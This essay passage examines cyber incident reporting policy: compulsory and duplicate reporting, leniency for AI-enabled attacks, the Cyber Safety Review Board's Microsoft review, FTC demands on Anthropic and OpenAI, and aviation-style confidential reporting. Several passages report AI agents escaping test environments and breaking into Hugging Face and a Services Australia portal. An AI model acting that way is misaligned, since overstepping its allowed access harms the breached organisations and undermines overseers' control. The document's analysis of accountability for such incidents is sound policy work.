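The best argument for compulsory reporting is that few victims report voluntarily. In the UK, 323 organisations told the national Report Fraud service about a ransomware attack between April 2025 and March 2026, according to *Why UK ransomware victims stay silent* (Heaton, 2026). Their reported losses totalled £270,000, or about £836 each. Heaton notes that a single attack on a medium-sized company routinely costs more than that total. Some victims may have reported elsewhere or left the loss blank, but figures like these are of little use for setting priorities.

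Similarly, only 2 of 188 participants in Automated Indicator Sharing contributed in 2017, even though the scheme offered anonymity and legal protection. Removing the risks of sharing is evidently not enough to get most participants to contribute.

Compulsory reporting would also help analysts measure how common attacks are. If every hospital above a certain size has to report, analysts know how many hospitals the figures cover and can calculate a rate, which they can't do from news stories. The rate's accuracy would still depend on hospitals noticing attacks and obeying the law.

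The Chamber of Commerce disagrees, warning that compulsory information-sharing tends to make companies share less, especially when legal protection is weak. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to report, and its argument applies more to informal warnings between companies than to basic incident reports. But it has a point about candour, because a company that fears punishment will probably put as little as possible on a form the law forces it to send.

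### Duplicate reports

In 2023, a government council counted 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. The agencies used 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three accepted another agency's form. HackerOne's *Report Smarter, Not Harder* gives a total of at least 52, which includes requirements still in development. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes more planned rules, which would give government contractors 72 hours to report a breach. Companies that work abroad face further deadlines, including six hours in India.

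Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that an electricity or water company may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The company has to write these reports while it is still trying to get the attacker out. Healey and Dab quote estimates that some large firms spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on regulatory compliance of all kinds, of which incident reporting is only a part.

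HackerOne, a security company, wants CISA to accept a report that a victim has already sent to another agency and to ask for anything missing. This would save work, but a company's notice to its investors is unlikely to include ATT&CK techniques or the attacker's internet address. Healey and Dab suggest a clearinghouse, a central office that would receive each report once and send each agency the details it needs. That seems better for AI-enabled attacks because the office could match a victim's report with one from an AI provider, though it would also hold a lot of sensitive data in one place.

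National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies can't judge the result until CISA publishes the rule.

### Premature reports and cautious lawyers

Short deadlines also lead companies to report things that turn out to be wrong. In *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage*, Hengesbaugh, writing as a lawyer who advises companies on breaches, explains that an extortionist may name a company on a public website and send samples of "stolen" files that, on inspection, belong to somebody else or appear to be AI-generated. A company that reports immediately could report a breach that never happened.

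If a supplier warns all its customers before it knows whose data the attacker took, it may start the customers' legal deadlines and occupy their security staff unnecessarily. Hengesbaugh therefore advises companies to check the facts before they send privacy notices. This is reasonable advice for a client, but the delay may leave the attacker's next target without a warning.

Hengesbaugh also suggests that a wave of attacks may change what counts as material. Investors who expect every company to suffer break-ins may no longer consider an ordinary one important, in which case the company wouldn't have to report it to the SEC. The number of SEC reports could then fall while attacks rise, which would mislead anyone using those reports to track AI-enabled attacks.

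### Leniency for AI-powered attacks

The Trump administration has tried both threats and leniency to encourage reporting. In October 2026 its AI task force warned AI developers to report and deal with safety incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). On 13 November the task force recommended that regulators be lenient with companies for at least 12 months. It argued that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting and that earlier standards for punishing companies might be outdated. On 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage voluntary information sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

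Accounts of the November recommendation disagree about whom it covers. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, describes leniency for victims of AI-powered attacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also refers to companies affected by such attacks, if they report voluntarily and in good faith. But Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, takes it to cover AI companies whose models carry out attacks. The difference matters because a hospital that an agent broke into and a developer whose agent escaped have very different responsibilities for what happened.

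Uren thinks short-term leniency for victims makes sense, since it would be perverse to punish them for security that was adequate a year ago. But if regulators are more lenient with victims of AI-enabled attacks than with other victims, every victim has a reason to blame AI. Most victims can't tell whether the attacker used AI, and regulators would find the claim hard to disprove. The number of recorded AI-enabled attacks would then rise partly because of the leniency. Regulators could avoid this by being equally lenient with all victims who report an attack promptly and honestly, whether or not it involved AI.

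## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the FTC inquiries: using incident evidence to hold companies to account

A company can report an attack on time even if its own carelessness caused it. Determining whether a company was careless requires examining the evidence, and the US government has tried two ways of doing this. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked companies for evidence and published what it learned. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is now demanding evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI and could use it to sue them.

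### A board that could only ask

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Board, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane, rail and road accidents. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* dates the Board's establishment to September 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022.

Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA could assign the Board a case, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The Board also could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. It completed three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ extortion group, and a breach of Microsoft's email service.

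The Board's members came from government and industry and had other full-time jobs. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, criticised this at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). If the NTSB worked the same way, she said, its investigators would include Boeing's chief pilot and an airline's chief revenue officer. She also complained that the Board's first two reports were too simple to teach anyone much. The third, published in April 2024, was much more specific.

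### The Microsoft report

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves the person may open the mailbox. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, signed its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. Microsoft had meant to retire the key, which dated from 2016, in March 2021. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government mailboxes too.

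The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The Board interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, victims of the attack and Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft answered further questions in writing. Others had used their legal powers to obtain some of the best evidence. For example, in June 2023 the government used a legal order to get a copy of the attackers' disk from the American company that hosted their server. Many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized", which may have encouraged people to speak but stops readers from checking who said what.

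Missing logs limited what anyone could establish about the intrusion. The State Department discovered it through an alert it had built on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department lacked. Microsoft at first told Commerce that the attackers had got in on 21 June, but later found records showing access on 6 June. Microsoft could switch on the better logging for Commerce, but it had never collected the earlier data.

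Microsoft also lacked the logs to show how the attackers had stolen the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses and had confirmed none of them by the time the Board finished. Its public statements gave a different impression for six months:

| Date | What Microsoft knew or told the Board | What its public post said |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | It had a theory about how the key got out | The key most probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash |
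| Soon afterwards | It had found no such file containing the key | Unchanged |
| November 2023 | It told the Board that the post was inaccurate | Unchanged |
| 5 March 2024 | It told the Board that it would update the post soon | Unchanged |
| 12 March 2024 | It still did not know how the key got out | Corrected, with the crash still part of the leading theory |

Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also believe it had fixed the flaw. The Board's reasoning seems right. When the Board asked about plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing them would reveal confidential legal advice. A subpoena might not have helped, since such advice is normally protected from subpoenas. Microsoft issued the correction only after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

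The report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after an outage, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was old. The comparison with competitors is the strongest part of the case, because without it Microsoft could have argued that nobody in the industry did better. Google, for example, kept a record of the tokens it issued where possible, so that it could reject any it had not issued.

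The Board could only recommend changes. It wanted cloud companies to give customers access logs for free, keep them for at least six months, and correct significant errors promptly. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a Board member, credits Microsoft with significant effort on security and mentions its Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft announced that programme in November 2023, after the review had begun but before the report, so the report can't have prompted it. The corrected post is the clearest result that can be traced to the Board.

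### Dismissal and possible successors

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the Board's members, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described as a way to cut costs. This ended the Board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American telephone networks. Hanson reports that the seats were still empty in November 2026. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked for a review of the Board's structure before anyone revived it, because the Board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

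The gap was obvious that month, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) calls the organisations' own explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate.

Two bills in Congress would create a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would set up an independent five-member board with subpoena power, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The board would review attacks by AI agents, including near misses, without assigning legal fault. The attacks it reviews would be those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify. The other bill, the bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act of 17 November, would put a National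 Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

### What the FTC is demanding

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation became public at the end of September, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026).

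On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

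The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC enforces a law against deceiving consumers, which a company does if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its own incident records described repeated failures, the FTC could use those records as evidence that the advertising was misleading. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The law applies less clearly to victims of an escaped model, such as Hugging Face, which was not relying on OpenAI's advertising when OpenAI's models broke in.

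The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. It had also warned that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that the demand appears to confirm that warning. The evidence is mixed, because the FTC also sent demands to people it did not name at other AI companies.

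| | Cyber Safety Review Board | FTC inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets evidence | Companies volunteer it | The agency demands it, and can ask a court to enforce the demand |
| Main question | How did this happen, and how can others prevent it? | Did the company treat consumers unfairly or deceptively? |
| Likely result | A public report with recommendations | A lawsuit, a settlement or no action |
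| Position in early December 2026 | No members | Under way, with no published findings |

The FTC can get documents that the Board could only ask for, but other companies may learn little from them. If the FTC settles or drops the case, most of the evidence may never become public. Congress may also hold inquiries. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies when they take control in January, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

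### How a standard record would help

To judge a company's conduct, an investigator needs facts that can be compared across companies. If every provider recorded when it detected an incident, when it stopped the attack and when it told the victim, the FTC could see whether a three-week delay was normal. At present, it would have to send each company a 50-page demand for information to find out.

The company must then preserve the logs behind those facts. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the attackers may have been in its email system before 15 May 2023, the earliest date it published. An AI provider that deleted prompts after 30 days would lose evidence in the same way. In the clinic attack, the attacker asked for the email on 2 March, so the provider would have deleted the request by early April. If police recovered the attacker's server in late April, the best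 evidence would already be gone. Keeping prompts for longer reduces users' privacy, so a provider might preserve only those from accounts it has flagged or banned.

Investigators also need a dated account of who knew what. OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. The dates point to two possible failures, slow detection (June to August) and slow notification (August to September). Without the August date, readers could not tell the two apart.

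With enough such records, investigators can look for a pattern. Five late warnings from one company suggest a problem with how it is run, whereas one may be bad luck. The Board used this reasoning when it cited a second intrusion at Microsoft, which the company disclosed in January 2024. However, judging companies by their number of incidents can penalize those that look hardest. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its old test runs, and a competitor that never searched would have a cleaner record. The record should therefore include how each company looked for incidents.

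### Three parties, three kinds of evidence

In an AI-enabled attack, "accountability" could mean punishing the attacker, or holding the AI provider or the breached organisation responsible for its precautions. The evidence needed is different for each:

| Party | What an investigator has to establish | Evidence in the clinic attack | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who it was, and that they acted deliberately | Sign-up and payment details, the request for the email, the rented server | The account may lead only to a stolen card or a reseller |
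| AI provider | What it promised, what it noticed and when, and what it did next | Prompts, monitoring alerts, staff messages, marketing | Outsiders see these only if the provider shares them or the law compels it |
| Clinic | Whether its precautions were reasonable, and whether it warned patients in time | Login settings, staff training, access logs, the date it discovered the theft | It may not have kept the logs |

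The AI's share of the work matters most for the provider, which can hardly be responsible for an email that its model didn't write. The attacker is just as guilty of stealing the records if a person wrote the email, and the clinic had the same duty to protect them, though an unusually convincing email might make the clerk's mistake more excusable.

The strength of evidence required also depends on its use. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually has to be only more likely than not. An incident graded "strong" in Miessler's tracker, because a security company inferred AI use from traces, could reasonably be counted in a statistic, but it would be a poor basis for convicting someone or fining a provider.

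One organisation can also have two of these roles. Microsoft was both a breached organisation and the provider whose failure exposed the State Department. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built and ran the models, so there may be no separate attacker to prosecute.

### Learning and blame

Weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning about its agents and let the test continue. Other AI companies would learn a lot from a candid account of that decision, including what the staff saw and why it looked harmless, but a lawyer suing OpenAI would want that account too. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers edit the report, and they may replace the useful details with a sentence about improved monitoring. Wheeler told the Senate that many of the most important incident reports are already "legally vetted corporate publications".

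The government currently adds to this problem. Curi reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the president's AI task force. He therefore helps demand prompt incident reports while leading an agency that could use them in court.

Aviation has dealt with this conflict in two ways. After a crash, the NTSB investigates the cause, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its report as evidence, though they can use the investigators' factual findings. For lesser events, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The program's protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

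The argument for such protection is that it brings in information that would otherwise go unreported. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows, and has good reason to keep quiet. The same is true of an engineer who notices that an AI agent tried to leave its test environment and failed. If neither would report the near miss without protection, then protecting the report takes no evidence away from a court.

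DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed something similar for cyberattacks. It would have barred courts and regulators from using evidence against the company that volunteered it, and barred anyone from using the Board's reports in a suit for damages. If a company's response was inadequate, the Board's federal members could have voted to issue a subpoena, and subpoenaed evidence would not have had this protection. Congress never passed the bill, but the design is clever because it gives companies a reason to cooperate before they are subpoenaed.

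John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked the Senate to keep everything the Board acquired, "whether voluntarily provided or otherwise", out of lawsuits and regulatory proceedings. This would remove the DHS draft's incentive to cooperate, since a company that refused would get the same protection as one that volunteered. At the same hearing, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, defended subpoenas, saying they would help in complex cases where companies have a "profit motive" to protect information (Washington Times, 2024).

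Protecting the material that companies submit can shield negligence. A company that ignored warnings for a year could hand its worst documents to a friendly board and then tell injured patients that they can't use them. The DHS draft largely prevents this by protecting only material created solely for the submission, so the original logs, alerts and staff messages would remain available to a court. Patients would still lose the company's candid explanation, and without it they might struggle to find the right documents.

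Aviation is also an imperfect model for AI companies. An AI company's mistakes often harm other people, whereas a pilot may die from their own. NASA's system mostly protects individuals, and a large company with its own lawyers has a weaker claim to that protection. The closest equivalent would be a confidential channel through which the companies' engineers could report what they saw, even if their employer didn't want it reported.

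The aviation system's limits on protection are probably as useful a model for companies as the protection itself. A similar system could protect companies that quickly report near misses and honest mistakes, but not in cases of serious harm, deliberate misconduct or false statements. Under a ten-day reporting limit, OpenAI's notice to Australia on 10 September would have been in time only if the company had discovered the breach on 31 August.
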